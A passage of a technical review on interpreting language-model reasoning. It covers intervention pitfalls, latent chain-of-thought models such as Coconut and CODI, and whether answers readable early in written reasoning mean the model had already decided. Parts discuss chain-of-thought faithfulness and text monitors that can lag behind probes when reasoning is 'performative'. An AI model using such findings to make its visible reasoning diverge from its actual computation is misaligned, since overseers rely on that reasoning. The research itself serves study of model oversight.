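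| Italy's score, with France at 6 | All countries processed: Paris, Rome | Only the leader processed: Paris, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (original) | 6, 4 | 6, 0 |
| 5 | 6, 5 | 6, 0 |
| 5.5 | 6, 5.5 | 6, 0 |
| 7 | 6, 7 | 0, 7 |

The researcher should measure logits here, not probabilities, because raising Rome's logit makes Paris less probable even if Paris's logit stays the same. In the first column of results, raising Rome's logit from 4 to 5 lowers the probability of Paris from 0.87 to 0.72 if Madrid's logit stays at 2.

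Raising Italy's score would show only that the second step can process two countries at once. To test whether it normally does, the researcher should also lower Italy's score from its original value and see whether Rome's score falls. A third country with almost no score, such as Norway, would be a useful comparison. If raising Norway's score raises Oslo's as much as raising Italy's raises Rome's, the model can use an added candidate, but this does not establish that Italy was contributing before the intervention.

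The swaps described above do not separate these possibilities, because they replace the leading candidate. Strengthening the correct bridge entity, as Yang and colleagues did with Stevie Wonder, does not either. Lindsey and colleagues came closer when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Before the second line of a poem, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active as possible last words. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed both and added "green", which affected the last word only if they did so at the line break. This shows that the planned words mattered, but suppressing them together does not show whether "habit" had an influence of its own. The experiment also tested rhyming rather than two-hop questions.

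Results from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may soon settle on one of several competing candidates. They blended the input vectors of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the lower layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other. If an ambiguous person's birthplace behaves in the same way, the second step might receive only one country. However, the blend is an artificial input, and when the researchers told the model to think about two concepts, it could represent both at the same position.

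A list of readable words can also represent something the words have in common. When the model had read only "shark", the lens displayed other sea-related words such as "whale" and "ocean". After eight animals, it displayed many animal words, including some that were not yet in the text. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a representation of the category rather than separate memories of each animal. Similarly, France, Italy and Spain might be readable because the model has identified a region. If so, raising Italy alone would show whether the second step can treat it as a separate candidate.

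### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put the model in a state that it would never produce by itself. In the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues set unwanted features to a negative multiple of their original value rather than to zero. Suppose Austin receives 4 points through Texas and 2 from its direct association with Dallas, while Phoenix has 1. If the researcher removes the contribution of Texas, Austin still wins with 2 points. But if the researcher reverses it to −4, Austin falls to −2 and loses. Texas then appears necessary, although removing it would have left the answer unchanged.

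In the swaps, when the inserted features represented a place that was not a US state, the researchers had to insert a larger amount of them to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt. Back-patching raises a similar concern, because a lower layer does not normally receive a state from a higher one.

The best remedy is to use states from ordinary runs, as the researchers did when they replaced one representation of an invented entity with another. Researchers who can't do this should try changes of several strengths and report the smallest that works. They should also make a random change of the same size. If it disrupts the final answer just as often, losing that answer is little evidence about the intermediate one. A change is much less likely to produce the specific final answer that the new intermediate answer implies by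 accident.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another could make up for some of the loss. Suppose removing Texas initially lowers Austin from 6 to 2, but a later layer then adds 2 points that it would not otherwise have added. Austin ends at 4, and the researcher measures a loss of 2 instead of 4. This correctly shows that the model can work without Texas, but underestimates how much Texas contributed in the original run.

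To measure that contribution, researchers can hold the later components at their original values while they remove Texas. Comparing the result with a run in which the later components can change shows how much the later layers compensated. Gurnee and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested the two parts of a probe. Swapping the part outside the lens directions changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the relevant lens directions at their original values. Most of the apparent effect had come from later layers rebuilding the new concept in the lens directions. Holding components fixed can create an unusual combination of states, so it is best to report both results.

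A third problem affects interventions that change only one direction in a hidden state. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a change can activate a dormant route, one that has no effect in ordinary runs, and produce exactly the expected answer. A network with three internal numbers is enough to see how. For an input x, the numbers are

(x, 0, x)

and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third number. The first number also equals x, but nothing reads it. The second number would affect the output, but it is always zero.

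Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and tries to insert the value from a run with x = 5. The researcher chooses a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, perhaps because a probe has found that it predicts x. Changing the state to match the other run along this direction adds 2 to each of the two numbers, so the state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same result the researcher would get by changing x where the network stores it, but here the change activated the second number and left the real route untouched.

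Removing the direction would be just as misleading. It changes the state to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0, so the direction seems both necessary and sufficient.

The illusion disappears if the researcher copies the first two numbers in full from the run with x = 5. The state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. In a language model, the equivalent check is to replace the whole output of the component that contains the direction. If changing the single direction has a much larger effect than replacing the whole output, the researcher has probably activated a dormant route. The researcher can also split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, then check that the first part varies between ordinary prompts, unlike the second number in the example.

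## Do latent reasoning steps hold several answers at once?

A model that reasons in writing has to pick a word at every step, which discards whatever else its hidden state contained. In a latent step, the model passes on the whole hidden state instead. That state could in principle represent several possible answers at once, so latent steps are a natural place to look for this.

### How Coconut and CODI work

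In written reasoning, a model's next input is the vector of the token it has just picked. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which leaves out the token. With h for the last-layer hidden state,

written step: next input = vector of the token picked from h

latent step: next input = h

After a fixed number of latent steps, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer. Training begins with written chains of thought and replaces their steps with latent ones in stages, starting from the first. The model learns only from the text that remains, so nothing specifies what a latent vector should contain.

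CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model writes out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces a fixed number of latent vectors between a start marker and an end marker, then answers. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, describe the training objective as a sum of three parts:

loss = teacher's error on steps and answer + student's error on the answer + distance between their hidden states just before the answer

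The last part pulls the student's state towards the one the teacher reaches by writing out its steps. It compares their states at only one position, so CODI does not require the third latent step to match the third written one. The student could reach the same state through different steps.

### The case for breadth-first search

Breadth-first search explores a network by following every link from the starting point, then every link from the places it has reached, and so on. Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut's latent steps do something similar. Their evidence came from ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. A puzzle might state that every wug is a fep, every wug is a dax and every fep is a blick, along with many other links, and ask which of two categories a wug belongs to.

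The researchers stopped the latent reasoning after one or two steps, made the model continue in words, and calculated the probability of each category it might name next. Several categories often had substantial probabilities after one latent step, and the probabilities were more concentrated after two. The researchers interpreted this as a search that keeps several branches open and then narrows them down.

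These distributions show that the model had not settled on a single next category, but an ordinary model also has a distribution over possible next words before it picks one. Suppose the decoded probabilities are 0.5 for fep and 0.4 for dax. In a breadth-first search, the next latent step would look up what follows from each. The probabilities would be the same if the next step followed only fep, or if the model had estimated from the question which categories looked promising.

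GPT-2 solved 97% of these puzzles with Coconut's latent steps and 77.5% with written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 34.1% with latent steps and 42.9% with written reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reproduced all four results to within a percentage point. If latent steps kept several branches open, we would expect them to help on search puzzles, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone how the model found the right branch.

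### What latent steps could compute

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a calculation as a network in which each node computes a value from earlier nodes. The network's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest path. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds, because the additions in each round can happen at once.

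They prove that a written chain can carry out such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to its size, and a latent model in a number proportional to the calculation's depth. The numbers differ because a token records one result, while a vector can hold the results of a whole round. For yes-or-no problems with an input of length n, they also show that a model with logᵏ n latent steps can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, a class that circuits of depth logᵏ n can solve. With the same number of written steps, it can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If TCᵏ⁻¹ is smaller than TCᵏ, a standard but unproven assumption, a model can solve more problems with latent steps than with the same number of written ones.

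The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. They also allow a different model for each input length, with vectors that get longer as the network grows. In their experiments, Xu and Sato used looped transformers, which reuse the same layers, because these were easier to train than Coconut. When the task was to decide whether one point in a 32-point network could be reached from another, a looped transformer was right 95.8% of the time after four passes. A model with written reasoning reached 81.4% with 16 steps and 100% with 64. These results support the claim about efficiency, but for a different kind of latent model than Coconut.

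The parallel results in these proofs are also not necessarily competing candidates. In the addition example, the final sum depends on every result from every round, whereas France and Italy are alternatives.

### Swapping an intermediate answer between problems

Liang and Pan trained CODI on a task in which every intermediate answer is known. The model receives a list of whole numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to calculate

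s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 9 and 4, the intermediate answer s₂ is 3 × 9 + 1 = 28. The final answer is 28 × 4 + 1 = 113, which leaves a remainder of 13. The main model was a small transformer with three layers and six latent steps.

On problems with two multiplications, s₂ was readable in all six latent steps. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, where chance would be 0.02, and trained probes recovered it almost perfectly. The last input, x₃, was not readable in these steps. The model seems to pass x₃ directly to the position where it answers and combine it with s₂ only there.

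To test whether the model uses s₂, the researchers paired problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂. For example, the inputs 9, 1 and 4 give an s₂ of 10 and a final answer of 41. The researchers replaced the hidden state at one position in the first problem with the state from the second, the donor, and checked whether the answer changed from 13 to 41.

In a separate experiment, they let the answer position read only one position among the latent steps and the two markers. The table shows both results for the positions where they report both.

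| Position | Swap produces the donor's answer | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | about 0% | 28% |
| End marker | about 0% | 4% |

The early swaps are strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer, because an accidental change would produce the donor's answer only about 2% of the time. The inserted state probably did not already contain the donor's final answer, since the latent steps do not seem to carry x₃. When the researchers gave the model a wrong x₃, restoring the correct run's state at a latent step did not improve accuracy at all, but restoring it at the answer position brought accuracy back to 100%.

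Swapping step 5 has almost no effect, yet it holds enough information for the model to get 47% of problems right without the other steps. This is probably because a swap at step 5 leaves the original s₂ in steps 1 to 4, where the model can still read it. A swap at step 1 changes all the later steps too, since each latent step builds on the one before. Replacing steps 3 to 6 together would show how much the later copies of s₂ matter.

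This experiment shows that a latent model can reason in sequential hops. It doesn't test whether the model holds several candidate values at once, because s₂ has only one correct value and the task doesn't require it to represent any others.

### Longer problems and prime moduli

With three multiplications, both intermediate answers were readable in most of the models Liang and Pan trained. With four or more, usually only the last one was readable, or sometimes the last two. This was still true with 31 multiplications, and giving the model up to 20 latent steps did not reliably make more intermediate answers readable.

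The arithmetic seems to explain this. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 reduces 50 possible values to five (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of the information about earlier inputs is lost. In general, multiplying by x merges every d values into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. A model can therefore often work out the last intermediate answer from the most recent inputs and a rough summary of the rest. If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, d is always 1, so no values merge and every input continues to matter.

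When the researchers trained CODI on problems with up to 32 inputs, it did very badly with prime moduli, and they could no longer read the last intermediate answer from the latent steps. Composite and prime moduli differ only in degree. A multiplication that merges d equally likely values erases log₂ d bits. The table gives the average over all possible inputs, next to Liang and Pan's reported accuracies.

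| Modulus | Average bits erased per step | CODI | Transformer without reasoning steps | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.38 | 91% | 46% | 100% |
| 42 | 1.33 | 66% | 36% | 100% |
| 45 | 1.07 | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 44% | 26% | 100% |
| 44 | 0.96 | 34% | 18% | 97% |
| 46 | 0.59 | 17% | 6% | 94% |
| 49 | 0.35 | 20% | 9% | 100% |
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 9% | 5% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | 9% | 5% | 29% |
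| 47 (prime) | 0 | 8% | 2% | 91% |

CODI's accuracy falls almost in step with how much information is erased. The transformer without reasoning steps shows nearly the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to latent reasoning. Written reasoning usually avoids it, although the low score for 43 suggests that individual training runs can also go wrong.

Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task, which had no modular arithmetic and in which they could choose how many operations merge values. In both tasks, being able to read the last intermediate answer does not show that the model worked through all the earlier ones.

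### Removing a latent step

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI on ordinary questions, using GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each with six latent steps. The researchers set one latent vector to zero, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed.

On GSM8K, the share of changed answers reached 10% to 20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. The effect was often largest in the middle steps. It was generally larger for Coconut than for CODI, and smaller when the underlying language model was stronger.

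Removing any one step therefore left most answers unchanged. Either that step contributed little, or other steps held the same information, as in the polynomial task. Some of the answers that did change went from wrong to right, so the changes measure how sensitive the answer is to a step rather than how much the step helps.

Li and colleagues also stopped the model after each latent step and asked for its answer. For most of the CommonsenseQA questions it could solve, the model gave a correct answer within the first few steps. On GSM8K, it often kept solving new questions up to the sixth step. But their measure counts a question as solved if the model was right at any stop, even if its later answers were wrong. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random, independently at each of six stops, would be right at least once on 74% of questions. Accuracy at each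 stop would be more informative.

### Influence that skips steps

To see how the steps affect each other, Li and colleagues zeroed one step and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens, read out at a later step. They did the same with written chains of thought, divided into at most six steps. In the written chains, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. If every step had influenced every later one equally, this share would have been 33%. The latent models had much less influence between neighbours and much more between distant steps. In Coconut, early steps often had their strongest effect on the last one.

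The researchers conclude that information often bypasses the steps in between, but their measurements also allow a simpler explanation. Suppose step 1 affects step 2, step 2 affects step 3, and so on, but the answer only becomes readable at step 6. Zeroing step 1 would have little measurable effect until step 6, where the effect would be large. This would look like a direct connection from step 1 to step 6 even though the influence passed through every step. To test for a real bypass, they could zero step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values.

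### Yes and no at the same time

The same study contains the most direct evidence about competing answers. Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, ran the models on each one several times with random sampling, and kept the questions that produced both answers. At each latent step, they estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and recorded the smaller of the two. This score is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and close to 0 when one dominates. They calculated it for each question before averaging, so a mixture of confident yes and confident no runs could not produce a high score, whereas a similar mixture could explain the averaged rankings of countries and capitals.

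The result depended on how they estimated the probabilities. When they inserted "yes" and "no" into a standard answer sentence and had the model score each version, one answer dominated from the first steps. When they used a probe on the latent vector, both answers kept substantial probabilities until a clear drop at the last step. They infer that the model's output favours one answer early, before its internal state settles on that answer.

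The drop in the probe's score at the last step could also mean that the answer first becomes readable there, not that two answers were competing until then. If a latent vector contains no information about the answer, a well-calibrated probe will give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, which produces the highest possible score. The early preference in the output is compatible with this explanation, because a model that scores a complete answer sentence can do further computation using the question, while the probe's only input is the vector.

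The paper's main text describes the probe as a prompt that turns the vector into word probabilities, but its appendix describes it as a trained classifier. Either kind of probe could produce a high score even if the vector were uninformative. Like the test with France and Italy, this experiment lacks an intervention that strengthens the weaker answer without changing the stronger one.

### Zeroing compared with swapping

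Replacing a latent step with a zero vector removes its content, but also gives the model an input it never receives in normal use. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after four latent steps, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. The table shows the share of legal moves on 100 positions after different changes to the latent vectors.

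| Latent vectors | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Set to zero | 1% | 9% |

Kshirsagar found that replacing the latent steps with random vectors did no harm, so legal play did not depend on what the steps contained. Testing only zeroing would have made the steps seem essential. The latent vectors for different boards were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The Jacobian lens could usually predict the next piece to be named in written chess reasoning, but it revealed almost nothing meaningful in these vectors.

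Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent steps improved the model's weights without teaching it to use those steps as a scratchpad. However, the model chose the best chess move only about 10% of the time, roughly as often as if it had picked legal moves at random, so it may have had no useful calculation to store. The results also come from a single training run.

Switch, another latent reasoning model, gave a similar ranking on maths problems. Kshirsagar reports that zeroing its latent vectors reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them reduced it by 19 points, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length reduced it by 9.5 points. Switch's developers took this as evidence that the latent steps matter. However, they tested only problems that the model had solved using latent steps. All three figures are also consistent with a set of just 21 problems, in which case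 the random vectors changed the result on two of them.

Swapping latent steps between questions avoids the unfamiliar input, because the inserted vectors come from a real run. Zhang and colleagues did this with Coconut in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Swapping latent steps changed 8% to 23% of answers and lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75% of answers and lowered accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. The researchers call the latent steps placeholders that contribute little to the answer.

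That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The models learned to use latent steps on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and not on exam questions like those in MMLU. They may not have learned to put anything useful in the latent steps for such questions. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written chain often states an answer that the model can copy.

Zeroing can show that the model is sensitive to a position, but not whether the position's content matters. Li and colleagues compared zeroing with average vectors and random noise in one of their CODI models and found similar patterns across the steps, which makes their ranking of the steps more credible. Only a swap can also test whether the model gives a particular new answer, as in the polynomial task. When a swap has no effect, the researcher still has to check that the two states differ and that no other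 step holds a copy of the original.

### From small models to larger ones

The clearest evidence that latent steps carry a usable intermediate answer comes from a three-layer model that learned only one kind of arithmetic, while the evidence that their content hardly matters comes from much larger language models. The studies also differ in task and training method, so model size may not explain the different results. A large model may answer many exam questions without latent steps, whereas the small one has to store s₂ somewhere.

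Findings about the structure of latent reasoning should be compared with results from other models before anyone extends them. In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) reported that CODI alternates between steps that store information and steps that compute with it. According to Kshirsagar, a later analysis found the same alternation in control models without CODI's feedback loop or its training method, so the pattern does not show that CODI's latent steps store information and compute with it.

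Liang and Pan also caution that their findings may not apply to looped transformers, the design that Subramani attributes to GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer updates the hidden states at every position on each pass, whereas Coconut and CODI add one new vector at a time. An intermediate answer in a looped transformer could be spread over many positions, so changing the state at only one might miss it.

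## Does an answer readable early in a written chain of thought mean the model has decided?

When researchers cut off a model's written reasoning and make it answer immediately, its answer often matches the one it would have given after hundreds more words. Some researchers conclude that the model had already decided and that the rest of the text was only an explanation.

The test goes back to Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut off a model's reasoning at different points and checked whether its answer at each point matched its answer after the full reasoning. If the two nearly always match, the text after the cut probably contributed little to the answer. They found that how much the reasoning mattered varied with the task and the model's size.

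Later studies use such forced answers to estimate when a model decides, which is harder to establish. A model has decided if further reasoning would no longer change its answer. Suppose the forced answer at some sentence is B, and a researcher lets the model continue from there 100 times. If only 60 continuations end in B, the model had a preference but had not decided. Yet each of those 60 chains would look like an early decision if seen alone. Boppana and colleagues note that such resampling can take too much compute for very large models with long chains. The studies below mostly follow one chain per question.

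### Answers that appear early

Boppana and colleagues compared probes and forced answers with a monitor, a second language model that reads the partial reasoning and identifies which answer, if any, the text has committed to. The monitor shows what a reader could tell from the text. They call reasoning performative when probes or forced answers can recover the final answer well before the monitor can.

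They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected exam benchmark that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. Both offer four options per question. They measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning than that of the other two methods. A value near 0 means the monitor's accuracy rose at about the same rate as theirs.

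| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probe value is about 35 times as high for easier questions as for harder ones in DeepSeek-R1, but only about twice as high in GPT-OSS. If the probe and the monitor both end near 100%, the difference between their average slopes is the gap between them at the start. The measure therefore depends heavily on how well the probe can predict the answer before the model has written anything.

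In 215 of 522 responses to the easier questions, the DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence in one option started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

But high confidence does not always last. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A researcher who had stopped at 90% would have recorded as final an answer that the model later changed.

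Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These were more common when the probe was less certain, making up 2.0% of steps in responses where it was consistently confident and 4.5% in the others. It was less clear whether they came before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations tended to follow the shifts, while in GPT-OSS such steps tended to come before them. The pattern also changed with the size of the time window.

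In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer after every sentence of its chain of thought. They report that its answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures combine four very different tasks.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Chains in which the forced answer changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
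|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| Maths questions with a numeric answer | 80.6% | 42.6% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 64.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 41.3% |

The last column seems to cover only chains with at least one change, since the share for tool choice would otherwise be close to 100%. On the maths questions, the model's answer changed in four out of five chains. The title's claim that models decide early fits tool choice much better than the maths questions.

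Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had "already reached" their final answer. How strongly this suggests that the models had decided by then depends on what counts as reaching an answer.

### First match and last change

One option is to count from the first forced answer that matches the final one. This makes decisions look too early, because repeated guesses can produce a match by luck, as in the CommonsenseQA test of latent steps. With four options, the probability that five independent guesses include the final answer is

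1 − (3/4)⁵ = 0.76

A stricter measure dates the decision to the last change in the forced answer, after which every forced answer is the same. Random guesses rarely agree for long, so this measure seldom mistakes guessing for a decision. But if a model has already decided and one late forced answer differs by accident, the measure dates the decision too late, after that accident.

The table compares the two measures for invented models that reason for 20 steps and choose among four options. The first guesses at random until the last step. The second guesses for four steps and settles on an answer at step 5, but each forced answer from step 6 to step 19 has a 10% chance of naming another option.

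| Model | Reasoning left after the real decision | After the first match | After the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses until step 20 | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Settles at step 5 | 75% | 85% | 36% |

Counting from the first match makes the two models look almost the same. If Min and colleagues counted this way, a share of 41% to 52% could come from models that decide much later. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because consecutive forced answers share nearly all their text and so are not independent. It is also smaller for numeric answers, which a model is unlikely to guess.

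Datta and colleagues used the last change in the answer. To reduce the effect of chance changes, they also counted a new answer only after it had held for several sentences in a row. Brief changes were common, with two to five per chain on multiple-choice and numeric questions in the Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, so some smoothing makes sense.

However, smoothing can also hide real changes. If a model finds its answer only in the last sentence, the new answer doesn't last long enough to count, and the smoothed record shows no change. Random guessing can look stable for the same reason. If a new answer has to hold for three steps before it replaces the first one, about 51% of 20-step chains of random guesses among four options would show no change. The headline figure of 32% probably comes from smoothed records, since weighting the four tasks by their sample sizes gives 31% with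 smoothing and 37% without.

Stopping the model early gives a more direct test of whether the remaining reasoning matters. Min and colleagues tested an existing method that stops as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. Average accuracy on five difficult maths and science benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 58.0% to 35.1% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 64.3% to 21.9% for a model from Nvidia. When allowed to continue, the models often corrected a wrong answer they had given twice, so agreement between trial answers did not reliably mean that the model had decided.

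The researchers' own method also waits until the reasoning has become repetitive and the model is confident in its answer. It saved 26.2% of tokens on average without reducing accuracy. This is well below 41% to 52%, partly because a stopping rule has to work without the final answer, which a researcher can see by looking back at a finished chain.

Datta and colleagues trained probes to recognise when the forced answer would no longer change. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probes detected this saved 483 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. On numeric questions, it saved 836 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Saving more tokens lowered accuracy further. The paper's main text reports a loss of roughly 4 points when saving 1,000 tokens on numeric questions, but the detailed results show losses of 9 to 19 points at about that level, depending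 on the probe.

These experiments show that the models could often have stopped earlier, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. To show that a model had decided, researchers would have to report how often its answer at the stopping point matches its answer to the same question after the full reasoning.

### Answers that develop during the reasoning

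Garcia (2026) used a similar test in *The Last Word Often Wins* and found very few early answers. Two Qwen 2.5 models reasoned through 200 school maths problems from GSM8K. Garcia stopped them after each step and asked for the answer. The table shows how often the answer was correct.

| Model | Before any step | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After the full reasoning |
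|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, the smaller model could already answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the larger model could answer 4.1%. Each figure represents only about four problems, and the confidence intervals reach 9% and 10%. The larger model also did worse than the smaller one after its full reasoning, which is odd. The way Garcia extracted the answers may have lowered the scores, since the same study reports extraction problems in other experiments. Even so, if these models had decided before they started to write, they should have been able to answer far more than 2% of the problems after one step.

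In a second experiment, Garcia gave a model longer and longer parts of a correct reasoning chain. Its accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 5%, 27%, 53% and 77% with one, two, three and four steps, and to 99% with the complete chain. The last increase is expected because the complete chain contains the answer, but the earlier increases show that the model could use the intermediate results.

Both patterns can occur within the same problem. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used probes and interventions to study when models solve each part of controlled arithmetic problems. They found that the models solved single-step parts before the written reasoning began and more complicated calculations during it.

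### Task, answer format and prior knowledge

The studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A question about the meaning of a historical term mostly requires the model to recall a fact, which it can do in one forward pass. A school maths problem requires several calculations that build on one another. Datta and colleagues found this contrast within a single study. When they stopped Qwen3-4B before it had written any reasoning, its accuracy fell by 14.6 points on multiple-choice questions and by 60.3 points on numeric ones.

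The answer format differs too. Even when a model knows nothing about a four-option question, its early pick will match its final answer about a quarter of the time if the two are unrelated. Early and final numeric answers will hardly ever match by chance. In the experiments by Datta and colleagues, the numeric questions came from a different dataset than the multiple-choice ones, so either the format or the kind of problem could have caused the difference. Asking the same questions with and without options would separate the two.

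The studies also count different things. Garcia counted early answers only if they were correct, while Datta and colleagues counted any answer that stayed the same. This difference matters most on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues report that the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of chains, but the model answered only 5.2% of the questions correctly. Even if every correct answer came from these chains, 87% of the unchanging answers would still have been wrong. Some may have been real but mistaken decisions, and others may have been default guesses that the reasoning never replaced.

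Prior knowledge helps explain the differences between models. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its output, using probes to predict each model's final answers to MMLU-Redux questions. At the start of the reasoning, the probes were generally more accurate for larger models. The probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model began near chance and improved mainly in the second half. The researchers suggest that larger models have more of the required knowledge in their weights. But size cannot be the only factor, because the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

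A model can start with a strong preference for an answer and still use its reasoning. If it immediately recalls the right answer to 90% of exam questions, a probe can be about 90% accurate before the model writes its first word. The reasoning may still correct the other 10%, as it did with the Python question. High average accuracy at the start shows that the reasoning rarely changes the answer on such questions, but it doesn't show that the reasoning couldn't change it.

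### The final answer or the next mention

Models often discuss several candidates before they choose one. Just before a model names a candidate, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to find the final answer could pick up this information instead, and would then succeed whenever the model is about to mention the answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated whether an answer is readable from whether the model has decided on it. They used an artificial reasoning task, DecisionDepth, in which every candidate appears exactly once in the problem and in the same role, so superficial cues don't reveal the answer. They used only chains that ended in the correct answer, and took the hidden state one token before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one.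 They trained two probes of the same kind on these states, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer.

| Model | Next candidate named (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The baselines are the accuracy of random guessing. For the next candidate, the guess excludes the right answer because the model never names it at these positions. The probes predicted the next mention very well but the final answer hardly at all. A probe trained on the final answer reached 85.7% accuracy one token before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens earlier and fell to 38.9% two tokens after the mention. If the probe had detected a decision, its accuracy should not have fallen so quickly.

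To check that the probe could detect the final answer, Han and colleagues added the vector of the correct candidate to the hidden states. For the Qwen model, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7% when they added the vector at a tenth of its full strength, and was 24.9% at about a thirtieth. The probe would therefore have detected a strong signal of this form at the positions they tested. The model could still have represented its answer more weakly or in another form. The experiment also provides no evidence about chains in which the model never names a wrong candidate first.

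The same researchers found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. They used the type of probe from Boppana and colleagues, which combines information from the whole chain so far, and tested every position where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. In one of the two layers they examined, the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, while the probe for the final answer beat its own by 63. The difference was nearly the same in the other layer.

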